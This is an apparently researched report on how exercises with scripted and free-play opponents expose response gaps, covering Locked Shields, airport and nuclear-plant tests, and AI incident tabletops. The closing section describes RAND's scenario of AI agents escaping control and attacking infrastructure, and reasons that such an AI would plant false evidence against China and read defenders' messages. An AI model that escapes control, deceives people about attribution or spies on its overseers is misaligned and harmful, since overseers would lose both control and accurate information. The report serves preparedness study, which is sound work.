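In 2026 the teams had from 13 to 21 April to train and get to know the network, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). The live attacks came on 22 and 23 April, when each team had to find and close security holes, remove attackers who had already got in, and keep power, communications and other services running.

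The blue teams are not allowed to attack anyone or disconnect their systems from the network. If they could disconnect, that would be their safest defence. But a company with ransomware spreading through its offices may well decide to shut systems down, and the blue teams never get to practise that decision.

A control group called the White Team adds other work through injects. Lawyers answer questions about international law, press officers deal with journalists, and investigators examine evidence from the attacks. *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)*, a 2019 overview, explains that organisers of international exercises added such tasks because technical defence alone no longer seemed enough. This part of Locked Shields works much like Central City's chlorine spill.

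### Who keeps the score

| What a blue team has to do | How the organisers score it |
|---|---|
| Keep services reachable | Software checks them automatically |
| Keep services usable | People playing ordinary users try them out |
| Protect secret data and stop tampering | The red team records what it stole or altered |
| Report, handle the media, answer legal questions, solve forensic tasks | Separate scores, with written reasons where a person gives them |

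Adjudication in Locked Shields depends much less on judgement than it did in Millennium Challenge. Software records when a website is down. Attackers show that they have broken into a machine by submitting a "flag", a string of characters that the organisers hid there. A referee can still mark a press release harshly, but the team learns why during the exercise and can improve the next one.

The organisers also do not need a reset like the one in Millennium Challenge, because after a successful attack the defending team loses points and the exercise moves on to the next objective. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes a smaller exercise modelled on Locked Shields, with 40 participants, in which a team in trouble could ask the technicians for help in exchange for penalty points. This gets the team back into the exercise quickly while keeping a record of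 what went wrong.

Scores from different years are harder to compare. In 2025 the centre redesigned its scoring to reward collaboration and resilience, so a country that finished higher than in 2024 may have improved or may suit the new rules better.

### Twenty objectives on a timetable

According to Ottis, the red team follows "a pre-determined campaign plan, which is based on timed objectives", but it can use any type of attack.

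Kasak's briefing shows what such a plan looks like. The 2013 campaign had at least twenty numbered objectives, each targeting a named machine. The first was to deface a web page and point to malicious software as a distraction. The second was to steal from an aid organisation's chat server, then delete its contents and do as much damage as possible to keep the defenders busy. The third was to change the bank account numbers on the aid organisation's donations page, and the plan specified which file to alter. The twentieth was to replace the video that a television tower was broadcasting.

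The planners clearly thought like attackers, since the early objectives draw the defenders' attention away from other work. But they set the distraction in advance. If a blue team had ignored the defaced page and guarded the donations page, the red team would still have had to go for the bank details, because that was objective three.

Within a single objective, the red team could choose its methods and adapt to the defenders. If the defenders had repaired the website flaw that the planners expected an attacker to use, the red team could look for one of the back doors installed beforehand, try to break in through a neighbouring machine, or write a new program that their antivirus software would not recognise.

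| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which machine to attack, and to what end | The planners |
| When to attack it | The planners |
| Which weaknesses the network has at the start | The planners, identically for all teams |
| Which tools and techniques to use | The red team |
| What to try after a failed attempt | The red team, within the objective |
| Whether to abandon a strong target for a weak one | Mostly the planners, through the timetable |

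The last two rows are inferences from Ottis's two rules, and attackers may have more leeway in practice. Locked Shields scripts the overall campaign but gives the red team free play within each attack. The opposing force in Canada's Maple Resolve had similar freedom, choosing its tactics within phases that the organisers had set. The opposing force at the National Training Center has more freedom, because it decides where to concentrate its strength.

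The freedom to choose techniques also depends on the attackers' skill. After the 2013 exercise, Kasak wanted a better-trained red team that knew more about evading antivirus software and had more experts in attacking network equipment. AFCEA, an American association for military communications, reports that red team candidates now go through an extensive evaluation.

The red team does not win or lose, because the prize goes to a blue team. NATO's own team won it in 2013. *NATO Team Wins the Locked Shields Cyber Defence Exercise* (El Derecho del Ciberespacio, 2013) quotes Jaan Priisalu, who led the White Team that year, as saying the attackers "had to work a lot harder to keep the difficulty level high". So the attackers do respond to how good the defenders are, but they do it to keep the exercise difficult, whereas a hostile state would prefer a defence that was easy to beat.

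### Why the organisers want equal attacks

If one red team could freely choose its targets among sixteen blue teams, the results would be unfair. The attackers might concentrate on the weakest team because it was easy, or on last year's winner for the challenge. In the smaller exercise modelled on Locked Shields, the attackers carefully followed a prepared scenario so that every blue team had an equal load.

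American student competitions show two other ways to handle the problem. In the regional rounds of the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, the attackers usually had what one of them called "a free for all". For the national final, the organisers assigned two attackers to each student team and told them to deal with that team first. The same attacker thought the 2013 final was the fairest he had seen, but in Cobalt Strike's *National CCDC Red Team* (2013) he recalls his girlfriend's objection that one team might get less skilled opponents. Her objection is sound, and a fixed campaign avoids that risk better than fixed pairs do. Fixed pairs did, however, let attackers spend the whole event studying one team.

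### What ten teams missed in 2013

Kasak's briefing contains the clearest published findings about the defenders. Ten teams of about ten people took part, each with one or two legal advisers.

Their worst result came from an attack on the routes that data takes between networks. Networks exchange lists of the addresses they can reach through the Border Gateway Protocol, and an attacker who announces a false route can divert someone else's traffic to himself. Only one of the ten teams successfully countered the attack, although Kasak writes that the countermeasure would have been easy.

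Because all ten teams faced the same attack on the same network, the result suggests that defenders generally lacked a particular skill. If the red team had chosen its attacks freely, it might have hijacked the routes of only two teams, and two failures would have been much weaker evidence. It might also never have tried route hijacking, since stealing a database through an old website flaw was probably easier.

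Information sharing failed too. Teams reported back doors and weaknesses to each other at the beginning, yet attackers still exploited many of them on the second day. The teams had put the warnings in a chat channel that filled up too fast for anyone to follow. Kasak suspected that competition also played a part, even though teams earned points for sharing. Allied countries under a real attack would not be competing to win, but they could still miss warnings in a flooded channel.

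He also found that common free hacking tools no longer worked against the teams unless the attackers customised them, while specially written malware remained hard to stop. The teams had hardly improved over the years at securing custom-built websites. They also encrypted files they considered sensitive, which left the people playing office staff unable to open their own documents. This kind of problem can occur without an attacker, but it is noticed only when someone is trying to work on the network.

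Only the winning team installed its own device to inspect and block suspicious traffic on both parts of its network. That may have helped it win, but a team that thought to do this was probably better in other ways too.

These findings are thirteen years old, and today's teams are very different. In DVIDS's *Maryland cyber personnel strengthen collective defense during NATO Exercise Locked Shields 26* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Bob DeLuca of the Maryland Air National Guard says the partnership behind his team began with a very small group in 2018 and now has over 150 participants. A team that size can assign a specialist to route hijacking, but it has more people to keep informed.

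A team's ranking is a poor substitute for findings like Kasak's because it only shows how the team did compared with the others. Nordic Defence Sector's *Swedish-French team on the podium at Locked Shields* (2026) reports that the joint team came third, but all sixteen teams could still have failed to stop the same attack.

### An attack everyone expects

Every defender in Locked Shields is at a screen waiting for the attack, so the exercise largely skips the stage where someone has to notice a break-in and persuade a manager to take it seriously. It also attracts selected specialists, some of whom join from other countries, so a good score is little evidence of how well the night shift at a water company would respond.

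The blue teams are also defending a network they have known for nine days. This is realistic for their role as rapid reaction teams, since a team sent to an ally would find an unfamiliar and badly maintained system. The exercise is less useful for measuring how a power company would defend its own network, which its engineers know well but can't rebuild in a week because customers depend on it. Companies that want to test their own defenses can hire a red team to attack their live systems.

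The exercise is also short, at two days. Five hundred attacks in that time put teams under much more pressure than everyday work does, which is one of the reasons Kasak gives for holding it. But a patient attacker could steal a password in March and wait until the summer to strike, while the chief engineer is away. Two days leaves no time for that kind of waiting, or for a tired team to learn how it would organise its third week of a crisis.

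### Working from a list of injects

Two large American exercises, GridEx and Cyber Storm, test responses to cyber-attacks without attacking any networks. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the power grid, holds GridEx every two years for power companies and the agencies that work with them. Cyber Storm, run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers government bodies and companies in several industries. The organisers of both work mainly from a master scenario events list. Staff receive e-mails, phone calls and reports of simulated faults, and respond from their own workplaces using their organisation's procedures.

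Participants in a scripted drill can find out that the emergency contact at the regulator has retired, which a blue team in Locked Shields would not, because the White Team plays the outside world. But if a scripted inject has attackers opening the circuit breakers at a substation, the attack succeeds even if the engineers secured the substation the day before.

NATO's Cyber Coalition lies between the two approaches. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) describes the 2026 exercise, in which about 1,800 people from 29 NATO members and five partner states took part over seven days. Planners write broad storylines, each country adapts them to its own systems, and a red team carries out attacks on a cyber range. Before 2026 the teams defended an imaginary ally, but that year they defended digital versions of their own countries, which partly solves the problem of the unfamiliar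 network.

Adapting the storylines makes the results harder to compare. A map in Tallinn showed which countries had lost their virtual power grids. One of Ireland's two teams lost control for 10 or 15 minutes and the other never did, but an Irish sergeant major said "there was a lot of red on that map". Ireland had chosen to concentrate on energy and brought 18 people from its electricity company, its largest group so far. Other countries may have prepared for something else, so the map is weak evidence that Ireland's grid is safer than theirs. Identical networks and a fixed campaign would have made the comparison fair, but then no team would have been defending its own country.

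### AI tools in 2026

AFCEA reports that the organisers of Locked Shields added artificial intelligence to the exercise in 2024, and in 2025 they introduced what the centre calls "AI-driven narratives". By 2026 both sides were using AI, which, according to AM.ee, helped the attackers find new weaknesses and the defenders spot unusual activity faster. Some of the defenders' preparation took place at a Partners' Run in March, and Dynatrace's *Inside Locked Shields 2026* (2026) describes experiments with AI there. One of the two participants it names is Mauno Pihelgas, who wrote his doctoral thesis on automating network defence.

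This is weak evidence about how much the tools helped. CCDCOE's opening announcement mentions AI once, as one of the technologies that its partners help to build into the exercise, and it was published on the first day, before there were results to report. Locked Shields would be an unusually good place to measure the effect. The organisers could randomly choose eight of the sixteen teams to receive the same AI tools, then compare how many objectives the attackers achieved against each half. With only eight teams in each group, the comparison could detect only a large difference.

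In November the centre brought AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, into Crossed Swords, its exercise for attackers (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). The participants also worked with Daybreak, OpenAI's programme that gives selected users access to its models' cyber abilities. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month, probably the same one. The organisers seem to have concluded that professional network attackers now need practice with these tools.

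Cyber Coalition's planners have been more cautious about AI. One of them, Alan Sewell of the Swedish Defence University, confirmed that the exercise does not currently use it, according to Head Topics' news summary *Nato Cyber Coalition 2026 Tests National Digital Defenses Amid AI Threats* (2026), which attributes this to ethical and security concerns. The summary also reports a senior NATO official's warning that AI greatly shortens the time attackers need to exploit a weakness. If he is right, defenders who rehearse only against attackers without AI are preparing for slower attacks than they may face.

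Using AI on the attacking side also makes it harder to keep the Locked Shields campaign fixed. The planners can compare teams because they know which weaknesses each network contains. Suppose an AI tool finds a weakness that nobody planted, and the red team uses it against three of the sixteen teams before the day ends. The red team will have acted as a real enemy would, but those three teams will have faced a harder exercise than the others. The organisers could try the new attack on all sixteen teams and score it separately, which would keep the comparison fair and give the red team a little more freedom than it has now.

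## Which response gaps does each kind of exercise find, and which does it miss?

Suppose guards protect a site with ten entrances. They stop 90 per cent of attacks on eight of them but only 30 per cent on the other two, and nobody knows which two are weak. Three testers try to measure how effective the defence is.

Three testers attack a guarded site with ten entrances. The first picks an entrance at random for each attack. Over many attempts, he finds that the guards stop 78 per cent of attacks, the average across all ten entrances. The second follows a script based on the site's security plan, which covers only the eight entrances that the guards already protect well, so she reports that they stop 90 per cent. The third is allowed to look around first and attack wherever he likes. He finds a weak entrance, keeps using it, and reports that the guards stop 30 per cent.

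Each of the three figures is right, but for a different threat. The 78 per cent figure applies to a hazard that strikes at random, such as a fire that is equally likely to start at any entrance. The 30 per cent figure applies to an enemy who searches before he attacks. The script's 90 per cent applies only if trouble is confined to the eight entrances in the plan.

An enemy may stop searching early because it takes effort. If two of ten entrances are weak and he tries three at random, the chance that all three are strong is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 47 per cent, so he finds at least one weak entrance 53 per cent of the time.

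| Entrances probed | Chance of finding a weak one | Attacks the guards stop if he then uses the weakest he found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 78% |
| 3 | 53% | 58% |
| 5 | 78% | 43% |
| 9 | 100% | 30% |

These figures assume that a probe shows exactly how strong an entrance is and that the guards don't notice the probe. Organisers rarely learn that much from an exercise. If a red team attacks each of the ten entrances once, it will get through 2.2 of them on average, 1.4 weak and 0.8 strong. More than a third of its successes will therefore be at strong entrances, which need no repair.

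Which repairs are worth paying for also depends on the type of threat. Raising the eight strong entrances from 90 to 95 per cent improves the defence against a random hazard by four points but does not help against an enemy who has found a weak entrance. Raising the two weak entrances to 90 per cent improves the defence by 12 points against the random hazard and by 60 against that enemy.

### What evaluations of emergency exercises measure

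Few real exercises produce figures like these. Researchers who evaluate emergency exercises often ask participants how prepared they feel. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* reviews 15 articles, ten of which describe a single exercise and its evaluation. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* concludes that there is too little research to know whether the methods for assessing exercises are effective.

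After a pandemic tabletop exercise, more than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were "better prepared for a future health emergency", according to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*. *Managing infectious mass casualty incidents in port environments* evaluates a full-scale exercise in which 17 people rated their own competence. Their ratings rose by 18 to 63 per cent in five of six areas.

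Such a rise in confidence is a poor measure of response gaps. A participant who learns halfway through that the plan doesn't work ought to feel less prepared afterwards, so an exercise that exposed a serious gap could score worse than one that left it hidden. Confidence does matter, because an official who doubts her authority may wait too long to use it, and the port project's evaluators regard the rise as a relevant sign that training works.

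Confidence also changes with time. *Preparing clinicians for practice* reviews 23 articles on a related subject, simulations that prepare new doctors to be on call. All but one measured confidence just before and just after the simulation, and all reported an improvement. Carpenter and colleagues measured it again six months later, when the students had become working doctors, and found them less confident than right after the simulation. The effect may have worn off, or the doctors may have realised on real shifts how much they still had to learn.

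Some evaluators use better measures. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* summarises an Irish exercise with more than 200 people, in which observers saw how easily people became confused about their roles. The observers also concluded that testing too many things at once pushes the public health response into the background. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* cites a study by Alim and colleagues in which observers scored participants against a checklist.

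Governments' own documents describe arrangements more than results. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness* looked for public evidence of working health defences in Europe. It coded 21 observations on exercises and learning, some in more than one way. Thirteen showed that a mechanism existed and seven that an exercise had taken place. Only one explicitly showed a mechanism working in operation, and one came from a real event.

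### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

Testers get closer to the figures in the worked example when they attack a real defence. In a covert test, a tester poses as an ordinary traveller or visitor, and the staff don't know that a test is under way. In 2015 auditors from the US Department of Homeland Security took weapons and fake explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 out of 70 attempts, according to a leaked figure that Zenko reports in *How Not to Red Team*. The government classified the official results, so the department's inspector general could tell Congress only that they were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports (Roth, 2015, *TSA*).

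The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens the passengers, had a standing objection to such tests. In 2013 its head called the agency's own red team "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit, according to ABC News. The objection is partly fair, because a tester who knows the protocols already has the information that the ten probes in the example would provide. But Roth's auditors had no special knowledge or training, so the objection doesn't explain their results.

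Roth also pointed out that a terrorist "only needs to get it right once". Even if screeners stopped 95 per cent of attempts, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten attackers got through.

Screeners had looked better in the agency's own tests. Local officials ran those tests and struggled to find role players the screeners would not recognise. At forty airports, screeners did worse when an outside contractor ran the tests. GAO reported that the agency had judged its earlier pass rates unreliable and probably too high. GAO also found that headquarters neither required local managers to carry out the recommendations from these tests nor checked whether they had.

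The leak and the inspector general's findings led to changes, including a training academy for screeners. When auditors tested again in 2017, they still got through about 80 per cent of the time, according to an unnamed source quoted in International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. If both unofficial figures are right, screeners went from stopping about one attempt in 25 to about one in five.

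Guards elsewhere do better, though not well. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) reports that guards at federal buildings caught 14 of 27 investigators carrying a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. They also missed about half the items in nearly 500 tests run by the protective service itself. At veterans' medical centres, investigators walked into non-public areas at eight of 16 sites, according to Government Executive (2026). In 25 of 26 tests, staff did not react when an investigator in the waiting room drank from what looked like a bottle of alcohol.

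Covert tests are good at finding detection failures, which scripted exercises tend to skip because participants learn of the emergency from an inject. But a covert test usually ends once the bag gets through screening, so it doesn't show whether the airport could close a terminal or find a passenger who had already boarded.

### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, has tested their guards with mock attacks since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). By law it must do so at every plant at least once every three years.

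The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how inspectors tested plant security in 2025. They walked around the site, counted the guards, noted their positions, and ran tabletop drills on a model of the plant. With advice from serving special operations troops, they then wrote attack scenarios aimed at the weaknesses they suspected. A mock adversary force carried out the scenarios with simulated weapons and tried to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. A separate group of guards protected the plant during the exercise.

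The NRC's inspectors did much of a thinking opponent's work before the exercise by searching for weak points. During the exercise, the attackers carried out a plan that someone else had written and could use only the equipment and tactics in the design-basis threat, the official description of the attack that a plant must be able to defeat.

Of 33 exercises in 2025, the NRC rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. Between 2018 and 2025 it rated eight exercises ineffective, with zero to two each year. The 2025 success rate of 91 per cent, against attackers who had looked for weak points, is much stronger evidence of preparedness than the scripted 90 per cent in the worked example. It probably still overstates how well the plants would do on an ordinary night, because each plant has to provide extra guards for the exercise and so knows when it will happen.

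NRC inspectors can rate an exercise "indeterminate" if the guards defeat the attackers with methods that the plant's protective strategy did not foresee. No 2025 exercise received this rating. The rule suits a regulator that wants to know whether the approved plan works, because guards who win by improvising haven't shown that it does. But guards may have to improvise in a real attack, and the NRC's ratings give them no credit for doing it well.

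In April 2026 the commissioners approved a larger role for plants in writing the scenarios and decided that inspectors would stop rating exercises as effective or ineffective. According to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the agency will observe one exercise run by the plant itself after the inspection cycle that ends in 2028.

The staff's reasons, given in the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), are that simulations and time-outs can distort the outcome and that the ratings had created a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. The agency runs its emergency exercises in a similar way, with plants writing the scenarios and identifying their own failings.

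Edwin Lyman, the director of nuclear power safety at an advocacy group, said in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that the new exercises would be a "stage-managed event", like professional wrestling. In Gardner's *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants* (2026), the NRC said that moving from pass or fail to training significantly reduces concerns about conflicts of interest.

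The NRC is partly right, since a plant that can't fail has less reason to cheat. But the plant would still choose how hard to make its own test. Without ratings, there would also be no yearly count of ineffective exercises, so outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the guards were getting worse. The staff paper concedes that scenario quality could vary between plants.

### The guards who had seen the attack

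A test at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee shows what happens when defenders find out the plan. Y-12 makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the site and tests its guards itself. On 26 June 2003 the guards faced four mock attacks that staff had already simulated on a computer. The simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site manager suspicious.

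The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the participating guards had watched the simulations the day before. The guards denied that this had affected their actions, but the inspectors watched the same simulations and saw that certain early events would reveal which of the four attacks had begun. The inspectors concluded that the results were unreliable.

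The simulations may also have been too pessimistic, in which case the guards might have won all four mock attacks honestly. Because of the leak, nobody could tell, so the department learnt very little about either the guards or the computer model.

Inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, and several described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose. Before an exercise, one guard would follow the attackers on their tour of the site, and others would park lorries to use as cover. Managers replaced less prepared guards with better ones and kept six or seven extra on stand-by. Some guards had taken the batteries out of their laser gear or smeared the sensors with mud or Vaseline so that hits didn't register.

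The inspectors found no documents to support this testimony, and two employees whom witnesses named denied leaking anything. Their innocent explanation was that guards train most at the most vulnerable buildings, which the test attackers also choose. The inspectors still found the testimony compelling. They also noted that the guards' employer helped plan the tests and that its fee depended partly on the results.

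In 2012, when DOE inspected Y-12 after a real security breach, guards and their superiors again received the questions and answers to a knowledge test before they took it, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report*.

### Hired attackers inside banks

British financial regulators test important banks, insurers and market operators through a scheme called CBEST, in which specialists attack their real systems. An intelligence firm first works out who might plausibly attack a given company and how, and a red team then imitates those attackers. The European Union's TIBER-EU framework works similarly.

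The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments, in which the testers succeeded with 469 tactics, or 36 per company on average. The Bank doesn't say how many tactics failed, so the success rate is unknown. The testers exploited passwords that staff had left in spreadsheets and shared folders, helpdesks that gave access without checking who was calling, and missing security updates. Poorly adjusted monitoring also let attackers work unnoticed in the early stages.

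Companies had also rated their own ability to gather and use intelligence about threats, and their scores beat their targets in all four areas. Most thought they were best at day-to-day operations, which include collecting and analysing signs of threats. These ratings are compatible with the testers' findings, because a company may know a great deal about hackers and still miss one on its own network. This suggests that regulators should not treat the scores as evidence that a company can detect intruders.

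Few of these gaps were new. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators as writing that their findings "continue to highlight gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses". Red teams can keep finding the same weaknesses for years if companies fix only the holes that the testers used. Thirteen companies are also a small part of the sector, so testers may be finding the same problems at different companies each year.

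The Bank also runs stress tests, in which firms work through a scenario it has written. The 2024 cyber stress test found different problems. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that firms may be unable to move wholesale payments to another provider because the services are complex and custom-built. The regulators also wanted the largest firms to consider how their decisions during a disruption could affect the stability of the whole system. A red team that steals a password probably won't uncover either issue, though it can find weaknesses that a stress test is likely to miss, such as the password in the spreadsheet.

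### What the tests cost

Each live test at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000 in 2003. In the worked example, a tester probing entrances at random needs three probes for a better than even chance of finding a weak one. That would cost $150,000 to $255,000, even if one test were enough to expose each weakness. DOE sites therefore simulate many attacks on a computer and check only a few with people. This is a sensible way to save money if the guards don't see the simulations.

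The NRC's inspectors currently spend a nominal 393 hours on the mock attacks at each plant in every three-year cycle. The staff proposed cutting this to between 144 and 208 hours, depending on who writes the scenarios. They wanted to keep two exercises per inspection, because one may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test a single line of attack. The commissioners chose one exercise. If scenarios hit the ten entrances at random, two exercises would find a weak entrance 38 per cent of the time and one exercise 20 per cent. The inspectors look for weak points beforehand, so their chances are better, but running only one exercise still lowers them.

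Covert tests show that an opponent need not be expensive. GAO's investigators needed little more than a bag, a can of pepper spray and a believable manner. Most importantly, they had to be unknown to everyone at the entrance.

One study cited in *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* lists hierarchy and unequal power among the obstacles to practical exercises, alongside shortages of staff and money.

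### False confidence and false lessons

A scripted drill gives false confidence when it skips a part of the response that may fail, as Cygnus skipped contact tracing. An unscripted exercise can also give false confidence when the testers and defenders are familiar with each other, as they were at the airports.

Free play can mislead too, because players learn to exploit the rules. Mock attackers at nuclear plants have used "unattended openings", narrow passages through the security boundary. The NRC's staff say that organisers can't simulate these attacks realistically or give the guards a fair chance to respond, so it is hard to judge whether the route is a credible threat. They plan to stop testing such tactics in the exercises and to look for weak openings during ordinary inspections. That is reasonable if the inspectors look for them, but the same reform cuts the hours for those inspections.

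The staff also plan to cap the difficulty of scenarios with a scoring method that the industry is developing. The cap would keep attackers from using every permitted advantage at once, a combination that private guards could hardly withstand, but it would also leave the hardest attacks in the official threat untested.

A site can also learn the wrong thing by preparing for one particular red team. Suppose the red team in the example finds only one of the two weak entrances, and the guards raise their success rate there to 90 per cent. When the same team returns to that entrance, the site will seem to have solved its problem, and its average against a random hazard will have risen to 84 per cent. But a new enemy who finds the other weak entrance will still get through seven times in ten.

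Army units that train against a permanent opposing force face the same risk, and in wargames the red team gains experience faster than the blue. Sullivan (2024), in *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, writes that he commanded Red in nine of the twelve American wargames he had played over five years. Red players fight the same imaginary wars repeatedly, while many Blue players are testing their plans for the first time. An experienced red team exposes more weaknesses, but it may also beat Blue because it knows Blue's habits better than a real enemy would.

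The losing side can use a disputed rule or move as an excuse to dismiss the result. Sullivan says wargames are full of stories of Blue players who complained that Red had "cheated" or that its move "would never happen". Sometimes they are right, as they partly were about the ships' positions in Millennium Challenge 2002. Organisers can check whether the finding depends on what is disputed. If a red team crawls through an unrealistic opening, it has proved little about the opening, but if the guards also failed to notice the team gathering outside the fence, that failure still counts.

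### Seven kinds of gap

The table compares how the two formats usually work, though a well-designed exercise of either kind can do better.

| Response gap | Scripted exercise | Free play against an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear authority | Finds it well when real office-holders take part | Finds it only if someone plays the people whose permission the blue team needs |
| Supply | Finds the shortages that planners thought to include | Finds supplies that an enemy would attack, but may ignore ordinary shortages |
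| Public communication | Shows who speaks and how soon, but planners invent the public's reaction | Seldom tested, unless the opponent may spread false reports |
| Detection | Usually skipped, because an inject announces the event | Finds it if the defenders don't know when the attack will come |
| Speed | Times routine tasks well | Shows whether the response is fast enough to stop an enemy, unless organisers pause play |
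| Deception | Includes only the tricks in the script | Finds it well |
| Adaptation | Misses it when events ignore the players' decisions | Finds it, unless organisers fix the opponent's targets and timing |

The entry on authority is based partly on Dark Winter and Crimson Contagion. Sullivan adds Ivy League, a 1982 exercise that simulated a Soviet nuclear attack and gave the president minutes to react. Organisers ran it once with a stand-in and once with Ronald Reagan. The plan assumed the president would command from an aircraft, but Reagan refused to board it and wanted to stay in the White House. The exercise exposed this gap without a thinking opponent because the president himself took part.

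Free play can reveal the same kind of gap if the cast is large enough. In one of Sullivan's wargames, Blue's planners wanted to strike quickly at a nuclear-armed enemy, and were surprised when the official playing the president delayed his approval to think it over. He later told them that this would be the most consequential decision any president had ever made. If the organisers had let Blue strike without his approval, the planners would have overestimated how quickly they could respond.

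The evidence for using an opponent is clearest for gaps in detection and in handling deception. Covert testers at airports and red teams in banks got past defenders who were doing their normal jobs, and Van Riper surprised Blue's staff in Millennium Challenge. There is less evidence on adaptation. The battles in which Marines kept losing until they changed their techniques are the best example so far, but guards who did the same would not have received credit under the NRC's rules.

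Neither format tests public communication well, and in both Dark Winter and Locked Shields the organisers scripted that part. An opponent who published a false evacuation order during the response would make the test much harder, but the organisers would then need people to play the residents and decide whether to believe the order.

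## Who has played the opponent in AI incident exercises so far?

Most publicly described AI incident exercises were discussions of a prepared story. Two clearly gave the players a thinking opponent. In a simulation by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, one participant plays the AI. In the strategy game Intelligence Rising, teams play rival governments and technology companies. An exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, probably had a thinking opponent too. Organisers seldom publish full details, so there may be others.

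In some of these exercises the adversaries are people who break into an AI system or use one to attack others, and in others the adversary is an AI system that has escaped human control. Organisers can ask a former diplomat to play a foreign government, but nobody has comparable experience to draw on when playing a runaway AI.

### CISA's two tabletops

In June 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that runs Cyber Storm, brought more than 50 specialists to a Microsoft office in Virginia for a four-hour exercise. CISA calls it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir, the FBI and the National Security Agency took part. In the scenario, an attacker had compromised a system that used AI, so the AI was the target.

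The players talked through how they would tell each other about the attack and respond together. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reported that CISA did not reveal the details at the time, which is standard for a tabletop exercise. CISA has since released scenarios from the series, and its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the objectives. In a second exercise, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft playbook for sharing information and cooperating in an AI security incident.

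The most concrete published result is modest, and a scripted exercise is enough to produce it. Clayton Romans, a manager of CISA's partnership with companies, told Axios that the first exercise helped the agency work out whom to call at each company, and the companies whom to call in government.

CISA's announcements don't mention anyone playing the attackers. One objective was to examine how companies deal with a "multistage AI incident", which planners could have written as a list of scripted events or left partly to a person playing the attacker. If nobody played the attackers, the draft playbook missed a hard test. The playbook depends on companies warning each other, and an attacker who had already broken into one company's e-mail could read the warnings or send false ones.

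### RAND's runaway AI

RAND's political games in the 1960s included an enemy who planned, but its current series, Infinite Potential, seems mostly not to have one. The series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that RAND's researchers note has no agreed definition but often means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations so far.

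The most detailed public account is *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The scenario concerns a loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining it is hard or impossible. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players. They acted as the American president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

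In the first turn, a cyber-attack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories, for unknown reasons.

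The designers chose all of the agents' moves beforehand, and the agents never communicated with the players. The researchers adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, but within a run the players received the second briefing regardless of what they had recommended in the first turn.

Even so, the script clearly exposed one gap. The players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a runaway AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they ranked fast, reliable attribution among their most pressing needs.

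A thinking opponent would have made attribution harder. In the script, the players are told who was responsible after a week and don't have to work it out. An AI that wanted time to spread would have had good reason to plant evidence against China, which every group already suspected might be involved. One convincing false clue could have sent American forces towards Taiwan in the second turn, while the agents kept spreading.

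The same weakness appeared in communications. In all four runs, the players recommended responses that needed close coordination with companies and foreign governments. In only one run did anyone point out that the agents would probably have compromised the networks needed for that coordination. Whether a group noticed this depended on who was taking part. A person playing the agents could have read the messages and used them against all four groups.

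In every run, the players also wanted to strike back. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. Because no one responded on the agents' behalf, the players never found out whether isolating a data centre would have come too late.

Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. One run had only officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts. Smith and colleagues report how many runs raised an issue but not which ones, so it is hard to tell whether the officials had different concerns from the analysts. The officials' remarks are better evidence on some points. When people who have held senior posts say that the United States has not done the thinking needed for a response plan, they would be in a position to know.

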